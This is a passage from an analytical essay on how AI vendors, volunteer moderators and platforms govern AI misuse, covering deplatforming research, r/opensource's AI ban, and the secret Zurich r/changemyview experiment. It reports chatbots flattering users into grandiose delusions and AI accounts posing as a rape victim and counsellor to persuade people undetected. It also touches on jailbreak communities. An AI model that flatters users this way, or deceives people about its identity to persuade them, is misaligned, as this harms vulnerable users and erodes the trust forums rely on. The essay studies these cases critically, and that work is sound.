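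The moderators had practical reasons for being strict. They estimated that they received about 20 requests for exceptions a day. One person with an AI model can now produce a presentable project in a weekend, but cannot give it a year of history or three real contributors in that time. Moderators can also check a project's age far more easily than whether its author used AI.

Many good projects also fail these conditions. One developer had maintained a software package for nine years, without AI, and more than 300 people had marked it as a favourite on the code-hosting site GitHub. It no longer qualified because the developer was its only contributor. *Reddit's open-source AI ban is punishing the independent developers* (Popular AI, 2026) noted that the new rules also stopped people from using the forum to look for contributors. A developer who lacked the required three therefore could not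 recruit them there.

The language rule was even harsher. The moderators told people who did not speak English to find another community, because they could not tell AI-written posts from AI-translated ones. A programmer who had written every line of code by hand could lose access for using a translation tool to describe it. *Le subreddit r/opensource consacré aux projets open source bannit l'IA*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, reported accusations of exclusion and xenophobia. Popular AI suggested that posters could include the original text alongside a translation, which would at least give moderators something to check.

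The ban was also unclear about which projects it covered. More than a dozen commenters asked whether it excluded the Linux kernel, the core of the best-known open-source operating system, because its creator, Linus Torvalds, uses AI in his work on it. Wolvereness replied that Linux would remain welcome and suggested that incidental features such as automatic captions might also be acceptable. When asked how moderators would separate projects largely written by AI from ones that used it to look for bugs, Wolvereness said there was no "objective" way to apply the policy and that moderators would use their discretion. An unknown developer therefore cannot predict whether moderators will allow a project.

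On October 26, two days after the announcement, Wolvereness promised adjustments. Popular AI, a newsletter that opposed the ban, wrote that the gap between the announced rules and the promised exceptions remained unresolved on October 27. By then at least two alternative communities had appeared, r/TrueOpenSource and r/OpenSourceAIAllowed. Developers could post in either, but a new forum starts without the old one's audience.

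### Who decides for the community

The members of r/opensource had not made these rules, and not all of its moderators had either. Dan Brown, a moderator and open-source developer, learned of the changes from automatic notifications and found no sign that anyone had been consulted beforehand. Brown objected to the language rule and its wording, but credited Wolvereness with doing most of the difficult moderation work. On October 26 Brown stepped down, writing that life was too short for stress over "subreddit moderation drama".

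Reddit's moderators don't need members' consent for a new rule, which weakens the claim that people will respect community rules because they helped to make them. A few active volunteers can end up in control because nobody else wants the work. They may know the community's problems better than anyone, but the worst posts also shape their view of the forum. Someone who handles 20 requests for exceptions a day will naturally value a rule that ends them, while the harm falls on the solo developer it shuts out.

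Moderators can consult members before they set a rule. In August 2026 SourceHut (2026), a site that hosts software projects, asked its users whether it should limit or prohibit generative AI there. Most of the discussion favoured restrictions, and the company then decided to change its terms of service. Users did not vote on the change, and SourceHut said that its staff had made the decision and gave their own reasons for it. But the staff heard objections before they settled the rule, whereas the moderators of r/opensource had to promise changes within two days.

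A popular rule can still be bad for people who haven't joined yet. The programmer Armin Ronacher made this complaint about Codeberg, a European site for open-source projects. He wanted it to host the open-source software of the future as well as what its community approves of today, and argued that language models, if used well, could help take power away from large corporations. Current members may reasonably disagree, but newcomers have no say in a vote held before they arrive. An established community can also gradually lose the people who would have argued for a change.

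### Harm to people outside the community

The argument that members are the ones harmed by misuse works well for bad code and tedious AI pictures, but it fails when the victims are outsiders. Suppose a forum exists for sharing fake nude images of women its members know. Its rules could be excellent by the standards of self-government, requiring members to name the AI model they used and forbidding reposts and insults to other members. The members could vote on every rule and follow them all. The women in the pictures would have no vote, and better self-government would make the forum more efficient at harming them.

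Community rules therefore need an outside limit, which Ostrom's principle of nesting allows for. Local groups make rules on the matters they understand best, within limits set by a larger body. On Reddit, the company sets those limits, and it closed r/ChatGPTJailbreak, where members shared jailbreaks. For Mastodon, Muralidharan and colleagues describe a looser arrangement in which servers must accept a minimum set of common norms, such as a ban on hate speech, to exchange posts with others. A server that rejects those norms can lose its connections, but its members can still exchange posts with each other.

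## The dispute over whether enforcement reduces misuse or moves it

When a vendor or community bans people, they can often continue elsewhere. Supporters of enforcement think it still prevents a great deal of misuse, because most people won't bother to move. Sceptics reply that the people who do the most harm will. Both may be right about different users, so much of the dispute is about how many users of each kind there are.

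### Why several barriers might reduce misuse

The case for enforcement starts from the premises that each barrier adds effort and that many would-be offenders are not very committed. A user who meets a refusal, a deleted post or a closed account loses time and needs some skill to get around it. Someone who idly wants a fake picture of a colleague may give up after one refusal, while a professional fraudster will not.

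The argument also depends on how people discover misuse. Many find a community by chance, through a search, a recommendation or a link, and may never learn it existed if the platform has closed it. Supporters also assume that the alternatives are worse. A replacement site usually has fewer members and less content, so some of the people who follow a community there will lose interest.

Suppose 1,000 people each try once to make and circulate a harmful picture, and the vendor, the volunteer moderators and the platform's admins, in that order, each stop 80% of the attempts that reach them. The vendor lets through 200 attempts, the moderators let through 40 of those, and the admins let through eight, so 0.8% of attempts succeed (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008).

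This result holds only if every attempt faces all three layers and the layers fail independently. They rarely fail completely independently, because a very realistic picture is harder for everyone to recognise. If the same 20% of attempts got past every layer, 200 would succeed, and the moderators and admins would have added nothing. Layers are most useful when they draw on different information, as when a member of the subreddit knew that the neighbour's porch was gone.

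### Why determined users might go around them

Sceptics think a determined minority of users does much of the harm and looks for the least guarded route. Switching also takes mostly one-off effort, because someone who has installed a model at home doesn't have to install it again for the next picture.

The last premise is that users who switch are no longer visible to their former vendor and moderators, and now mix mainly with others who left for the same reason, with few people around to object. Bans could therefore make the worst offenders harder to observe and more extreme.

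If 30% of the 1,000 people switch to a route with no layers, all 300 of them succeed. The other 700 still face three layers, and about six of them get through. The total is about 306, compared with eight when nobody could switch. A fourth layer that stopped 80% of attempts would only reduce the total to 301, whereas keeping 50 people from switching would reduce it to 256.

Even so, 306 is far below the 1,000 who would have succeeded without enforcement. Enforcement backfires in this example only if the people who switch then misuse AI more than they would have otherwise, averaging about 3.3 successful attempts each.

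An offender who needs a particular audience also rarely has a route with no layers. The resident who makes the neighbour's picture at home avoids the vendor, but still has to get it past the subreddit's moderators and Reddit's admins. If all 300 switchers had to do the same, 4% of them would succeed, and the total would be about 18. The figure of 306 applies to people who make images for themselves or trade them in an unmoderated group.

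### Counting what a ban changes

A platform or its suppliers can also remove a whole community at once, which is called deplatforming. Let *q* be the share of members who quit, and let *k* be how active the remaining members are on average, compared with the average member before the ban. The community's activity, as a share of its earlier level, is then:

(1 − *q*) × *k*

Activity falls only if the remaining members don't become active enough to make up for those who quit. If 60% quit, the remaining 40% would have to become 2.5 times as active as before.

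A high *k* does not prove that the ban provoked anyone. If members who posted once a month leave and those who posted daily stay, the average posting rate rises even though nobody posts more than before.

The calculation also needs newcomers and the severity of each act. Let *n* be the newcomers' activity as a share of the old total, and *s* the average harm per act compared with before:

harm = *s* × ((1 − *q*) × *k* + *n*)

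Suppose that after a ban, 60% of a community's members quit, the rest become 1.5 times as active, and newcomers add 10% of the old activity. Total activity falls to 70% of its earlier level. But if the average act is 50% more harmful, total harm rises to 105% of its earlier level. A fair comparison would also account for how the community would have developed without the ban, since a growing community would have gained newcomers anyway.

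Severity is the hardest part to measure. Researchers usually count posts and use software to score how toxic, or abusive, the language is. By these measures, a thousand insults that only members read, and that may hurt no outsider, look worse than one politely worded post that can endanger a victim by giving their address. The measures also miss people who read and act on a post without replying. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2021), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, conceded that they could not say whether halving a community's posts while each user became 10% more toxic would be desirable. The formula would put harm at 55% of its former level, but this assumes that harm is proportional to toxic language.

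### On the site that imposed the ban

Reddit's 2015 bans are the best-known case in favour of deplatforming. The company closed r/FatPeopleHate, which mocked overweight people, and the racist r/CoonTown. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (Ahmed, 2026) cites earlier research which found that some users of these forums then left Reddit, and that those who stayed used much less hate speech.

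A ban may also prompt members to reconsider. In *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?*, Russo, Styzcen and colleagues (2025) studied r/exredpill, where people help each other leave the manosphere, a group of anti-feminist movements. They used 48 similar subreddits to estimate what would have happened without a ban. Activity on r/exredpill rose by 88% after Reddit banned the manosphere community r/Braincels and by 65% after it banned another, r/MGTOW. Russo and colleagues found little sign of such an effect after quarantines, in which Reddit hides a community from search and shows visitors a warning but leaves it open.

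The recovery forum was much smaller than the banned communities, so a modest number of arrivals could produce these large percentages. Posting there is also only a possible first step towards leaving a movement. Still, the sceptics' argument does not easily account for people who use a ban as an opportunity to leave.

Evidence from Twitter is more mixed. After the attack on the U.S. Capitol on January 6, 2021, the company suspended Donald Trump and about 70,000 associated accounts. *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* (Buntain and Snegovaya, 2025) tracked the news shared by 1,778 other accounts whose owners answered a survey. These users moved towards the political extremes immediately after the suspensions, then drifted back towards the centre over the following year. Matched Reddit users showed no such drift. However, conservative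 respondents were less likely to remain active on Twitter, which may explain some of the apparent drift towards the centre.

Other accounts on the same site can also fill the gap. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* found that deplatforming was associated with related right-wing accounts posting a larger share of content and being shared more widely.

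### On the site that received the users

Horta Ribeiro and Jhaver's team studied two communities that moved from Reddit to their own websites. Reddit banned r/Incels, a forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate, in November 2017. In February 2020, it stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a forum for Trump supporters, from posting. The researchers collected posts from the 120 days before and after each date, leaving out the 15 days on either side of it. They fitted a trend line to each period and measured the gap between the lines.

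On The_Donald, the number of daily active users fell 65% from its earlier average, while posts per active user rose 31%. Multiplying the two gives 0.35 × 1.31 = 0.46 of the earlier posting level, a 54% fall, which is close to the 55% that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues measured. The number of newcomers fell 30%. In the Incels community, the number of daily newcomers fell by about 215, from roughly 225 just before the ban.

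The researchers matched accounts with the same username on both sites to find out whether the remaining members had become more active. These users had already posted much more than average on Reddit. After the move, the typical matched user posted about 43% less in The_Donald and 31% less in Incels. Posts per user therefore rose mainly because casual members left.

The raw totals for the two 120-day periods are less encouraging. The last column shows the number of posts per user.

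| Community and site | Users who posted | Posts and comments | Average per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| The_Donald on Reddit | 80,002 | 2,954,705 | 37 |
| The_Donald on its own site | 38,510 | 2,670,797 | 69 |
| Incels on Reddit | 18,088 | 358,053 | 20 |
| Incels on its own site | 2,270 | 410,903 | 181 |

By this count, The_Donald's activity fell by only 10%, and that of Incels rose by 15% although the community had lost seven-eighths of its users. The trend lines measure the drop at the time of the move, while the totals include the next four months. Daily posts on the Incels site rose steadily over that period, and by the end had almost returned to their level at the time of the ban. The_Donald's later growth coincided with the protests after the police killing of George Floyd. The totals are also rough, because they include days when data collection failed. The communities clearly lost users,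 but it is much less clear how far posting fell.

The difference between a 55% and a 10% fall in posting matters because The_Donald also became more toxic. Among posts that mentioned the community's favourite targets, such as Democrats, the share that software rated as toxic rose 42% above its earlier average. If the same rise applied to all posts, a 55% fall in posting would mean about a third fewer toxic posts, but a 10% fall would mean over a quarter more. Toxicity among Incels showed no significant change.

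Members of other banned subreddits went to Voat, a Reddit imitation with very little moderation that operated until December 2020. Monti, Cinelli and colleagues (2023), in *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming*, compared r/FatPeopleHate with r/GreatAwakening, which spread the QAnon conspiracy theory until Reddit banned it in 2018. They used the surge in new Voat users after each ban, along with matching usernames, to estimate how many people moved. Some of the shares below follow from the numbers and formulas in their paper.

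| What members did after the ban | FatPeopleHate | GreatAwakening |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on Reddit and did not join Voat | 65% | 30% |
| Used both sites | 15% | 29% |
| Left Reddit for Voat | 4% | 20% |
| Left Reddit and did not join Voat | 16% | 22% |

About four-fifths of FatPeopleHate's members did not follow it to Voat, compared with half of GreatAwakening's. Some may have gone to a third site, so these shares are upper limits for how many quit altogether. People who did move generally posted less on Voat than they had on Reddit, but the toxic share of their messages rose from 25% to 35% for FatPeopleHate and from 28% to 36% for GreatAwakening.

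GreatAwakening also kept more of its social structure. Monti and colleagues counted two people as connected if they had commented on the same post, and found that 17% of the connections from Reddit reappeared on Voat. For FatPeopleHate the figure was 9%, no more than chance would produce. The researchers suggest that a shared story about the world holds a group together better than a shared target of ridicule, though two communities are not enough to establish this.

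Ahmed counted activity in the corresponding Voat communities for 90 days before and after each ban. Activity in the FatPeopleHate community grew from 180 posts and comments to 46,750, and in the GreatAwakening community from 3,727 to 36,051. A ban can therefore build up a rival site, but working out the change in total activity also requires knowing how much the old site lost. The share of messages that explicitly mentioned moving fell from 3.8% to 0.6% in the FatPeopleHate community as other conversation grew, so it is a poor measure of migration.

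Voat's existing users also encountered more toxicity. Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues (2025), in *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities*, examined six communities on ordinary subjects such as gaming, technology and funny pictures. Their average toxicity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, doubled from about 0.12 in late 2015 to over 0.24 by mid-2018, then levelled off. Newcomers made up most of the active users but few became central figures, so they seem to have changed the tone through their numbers.

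Tomašević and colleagues could not tell which Voat users had come from banned subreddits, and Voat's loose rules might have made it more toxic anyway. Its technology community ended up barely more toxic than Reddit's. But if the newcomers did cause the change, a full account of a ban's effects has to include the harm to existing members of the site they moved to. The researchers suggest that sites could limit how much new accounts post after a major ban elsewhere.

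A receiving site can also enforce rules of its own. Parler, a social network popular with the American far right, tightened its guidelines. *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023) reports that toxicity among existing users fell afterward, though some users left for other sites.

### Across all the sites together

The clearest measurement of displacement comes from Parler's temporary closure. Amazon stopped hosting the social network on January 11, 2021, and it returned on February 25. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) used data from people who had let the research company Nielsen record their browsing, so it included people who read without posting. The data also covered ten other fringe sites and apps. The researchers compared Parler users with similar people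 who had used other fringe sites but hardly used Parler.

| Change in the chance of a visit on a given day | Desktop | Mobile |
|---|---|---|
| Parler | −7.4 percentage points | −17.6 percentage points |
| Other fringe sites | +10.9 percentage points | +15.9 percentage points |
| All fringe sites, including Parler | No significant change | No significant change |

Parler's users had mostly switched to similar sites such as Gab and Rumble. A study of Parler alone would have missed this and recorded a great success. The comparison involved 996 people during six weeks of unusual political turmoil, so it can't rule out a modest change in total use of such sites or a larger one later.

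Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members organise harassment campaigns, withstood a much broader effort. In August 2022 a member made a false report that sent police to a Canadian activist's home. The activist started a public campaign, and several companies, including the security firm Cloudflare, stopped serving the forum. In *No Easy Way Out*, Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023) analysed the forum's complete public record of 10.1 million posts, along with its Telegram channels, web traffic and main competitor.

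Kiwi Farms twice went offline for about a week. Members moved to Telegram, where activity sometimes exceeded the forum's earlier level, but they returned once the forum was back. Its main competitor gained no significant activity. At the end of 2022, posting on the forum was at about half its previous level. The paper gives two figures for the fall in active users, one of half and another of around 30%.

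The most active 9% of accounts had written 80% of the posts, which supports the sceptics' premise about a determined minority. About half of these core members posted again after the disruption, compared with 13% of casual members. These figures exaggerate the losses because they count everyone who had posted since 2013, so someone who lost interest in 2016 counts as having left because of the campaign.

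The disruption also attracted 1,488 newcomers. Their posts were at first two to two and a half times as toxic as before, but fell to the level of older members' posts within weeks. The forum regained its earlier level of activity in 2023 and later moved mainly to the dark web. Vu and colleagues had no data on offline harassment, so they could not tell whether the campaign had spared any victims, even during the months when activity was lower.

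Bans on well-known individuals seem to work better. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2024) examined 165 bans of 101 people and compared each person with others whom platforms banned later. After a year, a ban had reduced Google searches for the person by an estimated 63% and views of their Wikipedia page by an estimated 43%. The effects of temporary and permanent bans did not differ significantly.

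Searches and page views measure attention to a banned influencer even after a move to a rival platform, but they do not measure how much time committed followers spend watching the influencer there. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the results may differ from Parler's because a ban on an influencer mainly removes the audience that came across them by accident on a big platform, while Parler's users had gone there deliberately and would look for a replacement.

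### What carries over to AI misuse

That distinction probably applies to AI misuse too. Someone who sees an advertisement for a "nudify" app on Instagram resembles the influencer's accidental audience, and removing the advertisement may be enough to prevent the misuse, whereas someone who already knows which model to download resembles a Parler user. The number of newcomers is also likely to fall, as it did for The_Donald and Incels, because beginners need someone to tell them which tools exist and how to use them.

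The results for people who quit are harder to apply to AI misuse. A person who leaves a harassment forum no longer posts there, but someone who leaves an image-making forum may keep the model and go on using it. Suppose all members are equally active, 60% quit, the rest carry on as before, and half of the quitters continue at their old rate in private. Posts in the community would fall by 60%, but misuse by only 30%.

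AI can also raise the activity of those who remain far more than these studies suggest. Core members of Kiwi Farms wrote about three posts a day because writing takes time, but an image model can produce hundreds of pictures in an evening. If activity is measured in pictures, it can easily pass the break-even of 2.5. Harm may not rise as much, because many of those pictures will be near-copies that nobody but their maker sees. But a single convincing fake can ruin a reputation, so even a large fall in the number of pictures may do little to help the person shown in one that circulates.

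When Reddit closed r/ChatGPTJailbreak, it could not delete the prompts people had saved, but OpenAI can change its models so that old prompts stop working. Members of a closed community also keep any open-weight models they have downloaded, and nobody can change those copies remotely.

Parler's closure is the most worrying precedent for cases where many tools or sites do much the same thing, because removing one of several similar image models may send people to another. There are signs of this among deepfake sites. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) found more activity on neighbouring sites around the time of recent interventions.

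We don't yet know how attached AI misusers are to their communities. Some may resemble FatPeopleHate's members, most of whom carried on elsewhere on Reddit. Fraudsters will probably be more persistent because they have an income to protect, even without the kind of shared beliefs that held GreatAwakening together. Researchers will also find AI misusers harder to follow. They could trace people to Voat because it was public and many kept their usernames, but a person who runs a model at home leaves no such trail. If a ban drove members from a forum to their own computers, researchers counting posts would see a fall in misuse even if those members made as many harmful images as before.

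## Where vendor policies and community norms conflict

A vendor and a community can each choose whether to forbid a use of AI, which gives four combinations. They disagree in two of these, but harm can occur in all four.

| Vendor | Community | Example | Why harm can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allows | Forbids | Undisclosed AI comments in a debate forum | The vendor doesn't know where the text will appear |
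| Forbids | Allows | Repeated, pointless cruelty to a chatbot | People disagree about whether it harms anyone |
| Has no rule | Has no rule | A chatbot that feeds a user's delusions | Nobody is looking for it |
| Forbids | Forbids | Sexual images of real people made without consent | Neither can reach every tool, copy and site |

Real cases do not always fit the table neatly. In the best-known dispute over undisclosed AI comments, at least one vendor's usage policy also banned them, but its model still helped write them.

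### The experiment in r/changemyview

On the subreddit r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to replies they find convincing. The forum had almost four million users in 2025, and its rules forbade bots and AI-generated content unless the user disclosed them.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies there, 1,783 of them by The Decoder's count. Their anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how they randomly assigned each new post to one of three conditions:

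- **Generic:** the models saw only the post.
- **Personalised:** another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
- **Community-aligned:** the researchers used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that they had trained further on replies that had earned deltas, so that it would pick up the forum's style and unwritten norms.

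In the generic and personalised conditions, GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 generated the replies. The system produced 16 candidates for each post, and a model compared them in pairs until one remained. A semi-automated account posted the remaining reply after a random delay of ten minutes to three hours. A researcher checked each comment for harmful content.

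Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and community-aligned ones 9%, compared with 3% for human replies. The comparison favours the models because each AI reply was the best of 16, while the human figure included even hasty remarks. The researchers also excluded more than half of the 1,061 posts they had answered because those posts had since been deleted.

Some replies also relied on false identities. The CMV Mod Team explained in *META* (2025), its announcement to members, that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The results therefore partly measure how well lying persuades people.

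The researchers found it worrying that no user had suspected AI during the experiment. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the forum's rules appear to discourage members from calling each other fake. When the moderators announced the experiment, they had to assure members that Rule 3 didn't stop them from discussing the accounts.

### How the moderators, Reddit and the university reacted

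The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025. They admitted breaking the rule on AI comments and apologised, but argued that the topic was important enough to justify it. The moderators replied that they would have refused permission. They filed an ethics complaint, asked the university to advise against publication, and told members about the experiment on April 26. They locked the experiment's comments but left them up for a time so that members could see what they had been responding to.

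The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Its ethics committee had earlier called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and given the researchers non-binding advice to inform participants as far as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university later said that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that responsibility lay with the researchers.

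Reddit responded more severely, and its chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the company banned all the accounts involved and considered legal action. The researchers then decided not to publish and issued a fuller apology.

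The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without deceiving any members. That method can compare the strength of arguments, but it can't show whether people in a live discussion would notice a bot. The Zurich team could have asked the moderators for permission and accepted a refusal.

The university's view that the risks were minimal also overlooks the trust that the rule protects. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, who asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. Checking each comment for harmful content could not prevent this loss of trust, because even a polite and accurate AI comment makes members doubt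 that other comments come from people.

### What the vendor's policy covered

Anthropic's June 2024 policy already prohibited using its models to convince people that they were talking to a human, and it explicitly banned fake comments. The experiment therefore broke Anthropic's rules as well as the forum's. But requests to argue against somebody's opinion are among the most common that chatbots receive. The researchers also falsely claimed, in a prompt asking a model to profile users, that those users had given informed consent. A vendor that read this prompt would have had some reason to think the work was legitimate.

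Anthropic has since gathered its scattered bans on fake accounts and bots that claim to be human into one section, according to its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). Two other clauses in the current policy go further, forbidding users to "circumvent the guardrails or terms of other platforms" and to submit AI-assisted work without "proper permission or attribution".

Reddit requires its users to follow the rules of each subreddit they post in, so Anthropic's policy, read literally, may already forbid people to use Claude for whatever a subreddit's AI rules prohibit. It might even cover a flawless bug fix submitted to Godot against the project's rules. Anthropic may have meant something narrower, since the 2024 version of the clause on AI-assisted work was about academic dishonesty. Either way, the company can't enforce the rule without knowing where the work ends up.

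### Cruelty to a chatbot

Vendors forbid jailbreaks, but some communities exist to share them. Anthropic's newest restriction, in effect since November 12, 2026, bans "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models, which many users consider harmless.

Anthropic describes its rule against abusive or cruel behavior toward Claude as narrow. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* reports that it applies only to extreme cases, in which users are repeatedly cruel with "no discernible purpose". The rule exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and model testing. The main sanction is that Claude ends the conversation, and the rule doesn't mention bans, as Sood (2026) noted in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*. However, Anthropic can close an account over any suspected violation of its policy, so users can't rule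 out a ban.

Anthropic's announcement of a ban on "abusive or cruel behavior" toward Claude drew ridicule and some anger. The A.V. Club's *Anthropic updates policies to outlaw "abusing" its imaginary friends* mocked the company for protecting a chatbot that types "Ow". IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026) reported that others warned the rule would encourage people to treat machines as if they had human feelings. It also noted that it was unclear how Anthropic would judge borderline cases.

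Most communities have no reason to make a rule against abusing chatbots, because an insult typed into a private chat doesn't bother their members. A forum that enjoys transcripts of people tormenting chatbots might even encourage the abuse. Anthropic can see the entire act because it takes place inside its own product, but it can't see the user's purpose. A novelist working on an interrogation scene and a bored user might type much the same words, though only the novelist is exempt from the rule.

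Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, objects to the thinking behind such rules. Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, published three weeks before Anthropic announced its rule, attacked the idea that developers should protect the interests of AI models in case they have any. The essay makes three main arguments:

- Anthropic trains Claude on a document that treats Claude's moral status as uncertain. When Claude then expresses uncertainty about its status, it is repeating its training, which is not evidence of an inner life.
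- Consciousness probably depends on a living body that has to keep itself alive, which language models lack.
- A very capable system that believes it has rights may be impossible to control.

In December, TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* reported that Suleyman had called efforts to protect model welfare "very dangerous" in an interview and had ruled out a similar approach at Microsoft "while I'm around".

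Suleyman is right that a model's trained remarks about itself prove very little, but they prove as little against consciousness as for it. Anthropic says only that the question is open enough to warrant caution. The biological argument is stronger, though Suleyman concedes that the science is unsettled. The argument about control is mainly an objection to how Anthropic trains Claude. A company could forbid users to be cruel without teaching its model anything about rights, although Anthropic blurs this distinction by letting Claude end the conversation.

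Even if models can't suffer, a rule this narrow barely affects most users, provided that Anthropic applies it as narrowly as it has promised. If models can suffer, communities are badly placed to protect them, because the models, like the women in the forum for fake nudes, have no say in what the community allows.

### Delusions in r/accelerate

Sometimes neither the vendor nor the community has a rule because neither expected the harm. In 2025 the moderators of r/accelerate, a subreddit for AI enthusiasts, announced that they had quietly banned more than 100 people who believed they had made an incredible discovery, created a god or become one. 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions* quotes a moderator who blamed chatbots for flattering users and reinforcing "unstable and narcissistic personalities".

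Ordinary rules on AI content don't fit these posts well. The users believed what they wrote, so they weren't trying to deceive anyone. A ban on low-effort posts might not apply either, since someone may spend weeks developing a theory with a chatbot. Vendors' usage policies don't fit well either. They list what users must not do, but here the user was probably the victim and the model's flattery was probably the cause. A vendor would have to fix that by changing the model.

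The moderators could spot the problem because many people brought similar claims to the same place. A vendor has far more detail about each conversation, including how the belief developed. But a long conversation about creating a god could also be fiction or philosophy. When someone posts the claim to strangers as fact, it is clearer that they believe it.

Banning these users may have improved the forum for everyone else, but it didn't end their conversations with the chatbot. It may also have cut them off from people who would have disagreed with them. The moderators judged strangers' mental health from their posts, so some of the users they banned may have been only eccentric or joking. Nobody knows what happened to these users afterwards. A report to the vendor might have done more for them than a ban, if the vendor had used it to find out what its model was encouraging.

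### Sexual images made without consent

Vendors and mainstream communities both forbid sexual images of real people made without consent. However, they cannot enforce the ban on home computers or on other sites, and stricter wording would not change that.

### Prompts on one side, posts on the other

Moderators see posts but not the prompts or vendor accounts behind them, while vendors see prompts but usually not where the output goes. The Zurich experiment shows how much both can miss.

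The vendors whose services the researchers used had requests containing posts from the forum, but could not tell whether anyone would publish the replies. The moderators could read every published comment, but not the instructions that produced them. Reddit had data on the accounts and removed some of them during the experiment for breaking its terms, yet Lee said that the company had been unaware of the experiment. When the moderators told the members, they could list 13 active accounts only because the researchers had given them the list, which somebody running a real influence campaign would not have done.

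Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded* asks why Reddit banned some of the accounts only after the moderators complained, when it had already detected others. It also criticises relying on volunteers to protect these communities. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that Reddit has since improved its automated detection. This may help with accounts that behave like bots, but it will help less when a person copies in AI text by hand.

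Moderators could report suspicious posts to vendors, but no vendor appears to offer them a dedicated channel. Anthropic's policy lists a general email address for reporting harmful outputs and mentions a thumbs-down button in Anthropic's products. A moderator could write to the address but couldn't use the button on text seen only on Reddit. The policy includes no promise of a reply and no explanation of what happens to a report. Anthropic's published total of banned accounts doesn't show how many bans began with an outside report, so readers can't tell whether such reports achieve anything.

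A proper channel would have to deal with several difficulties. The moderator would first have to guess which vendor to contact, and the Zurich experiment used models from three companies. The vendor would then have to search its stored outputs for matching text, which fails if the user heavily edited the text or the vendor has deleted its copy. If somebody ran Llama on their own hardware, Meta would have nothing to search.

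A moderator could also abuse the reporting channel to find out whether an anonymous opponent had written a post with AI, or to get that person's account closed. The vendor should therefore investigate without naming the customer, and should not treat a broken subreddit rule as sufficient reason for a ban. Because one awkwardly written comment proves very little, the most useful reports would cover many comments from several accounts. The vendor could then check whether a single customer had generated them all.

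### Whether the two sets of rules should match

Matching vendor policies to community rules would give users less to remember, and they could no longer excuse themselves by pointing to a vendor that permits what a community forbids. But Anthropic's policy and the rules of r/changemyview already matched on bots that pose as people, and the experiment with such bots on the subreddit still ran for four months. Better information would have helped more in that case than rewording the rules.

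Both sets of rules would also be worse if they agreed completely. If vendors enforced r/changemyview's disclosure rule everywhere, nobody could use a chatbot to polish a letter without saying so. If communities adopted the vendors' rules instead, the recipe forum would have to accept salsa recipes that nobody had made, and Godot's reviewers would have to spend time correcting code from people who did not intend to learn.

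Differences in policy also limit the damage from mistakes. Anthropic and Microsoft can take opposite approaches to model welfare, and people can compare the results before the whole industry settles on one. The moderators of r/accelerate could act on a new problem without waiting for a vendor to recognise it.

Volunteers bear much of the burden of what vendors permit. A vendor earns money when someone generates a plausible software project in a weekend, while the moderators of r/opensource receive the requests for exceptions. That is a good reason for vendors to help communities enforce their own rules, even rules the vendors would not adopt themselves.

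AI agents give vendors a practical way to apply community rules. An agent that posts through a browser has to open the community's page, so the vendor can know the destination before the agent posts. The vendor could train the agent to read the local rules first, then add a disclosure or refuse to post. This would not have stopped the Zurich team, which used its own posting software, and would not stop anyone who copies the text by hand. It also works only where a community has written rules on AI, and few subreddits have them.

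## Whether volunteers can enforce rules on AI content

Lloyd and colleagues found that few subreddits have a written rule on AI. Where a rule exists, a volunteer has to decide whether AI made a particular post, usually without help from the AI vendor that might be able to tell.

In the summer of 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's launch, Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman interviewed 15 volunteer Reddit moderators about how they enforce rules on AI content for *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2025). Between them, the volunteers moderated more than 100 subreddits, which ranged from fewer than ten members to over 32 million and included r/AskHistorians, r/explainlikeimfive, r/WritingPrompts and r/changemyview. The researchers sought out communities that restricted AI, so the sample leaves out moderators who welcome it or have never had to think about it.

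### What the moderators feared

Ten of the 15 worried that AI would damage relations between members, nine complained about the quality of AI posts, and eight expected existing kinds of abuse to become harder to manage.

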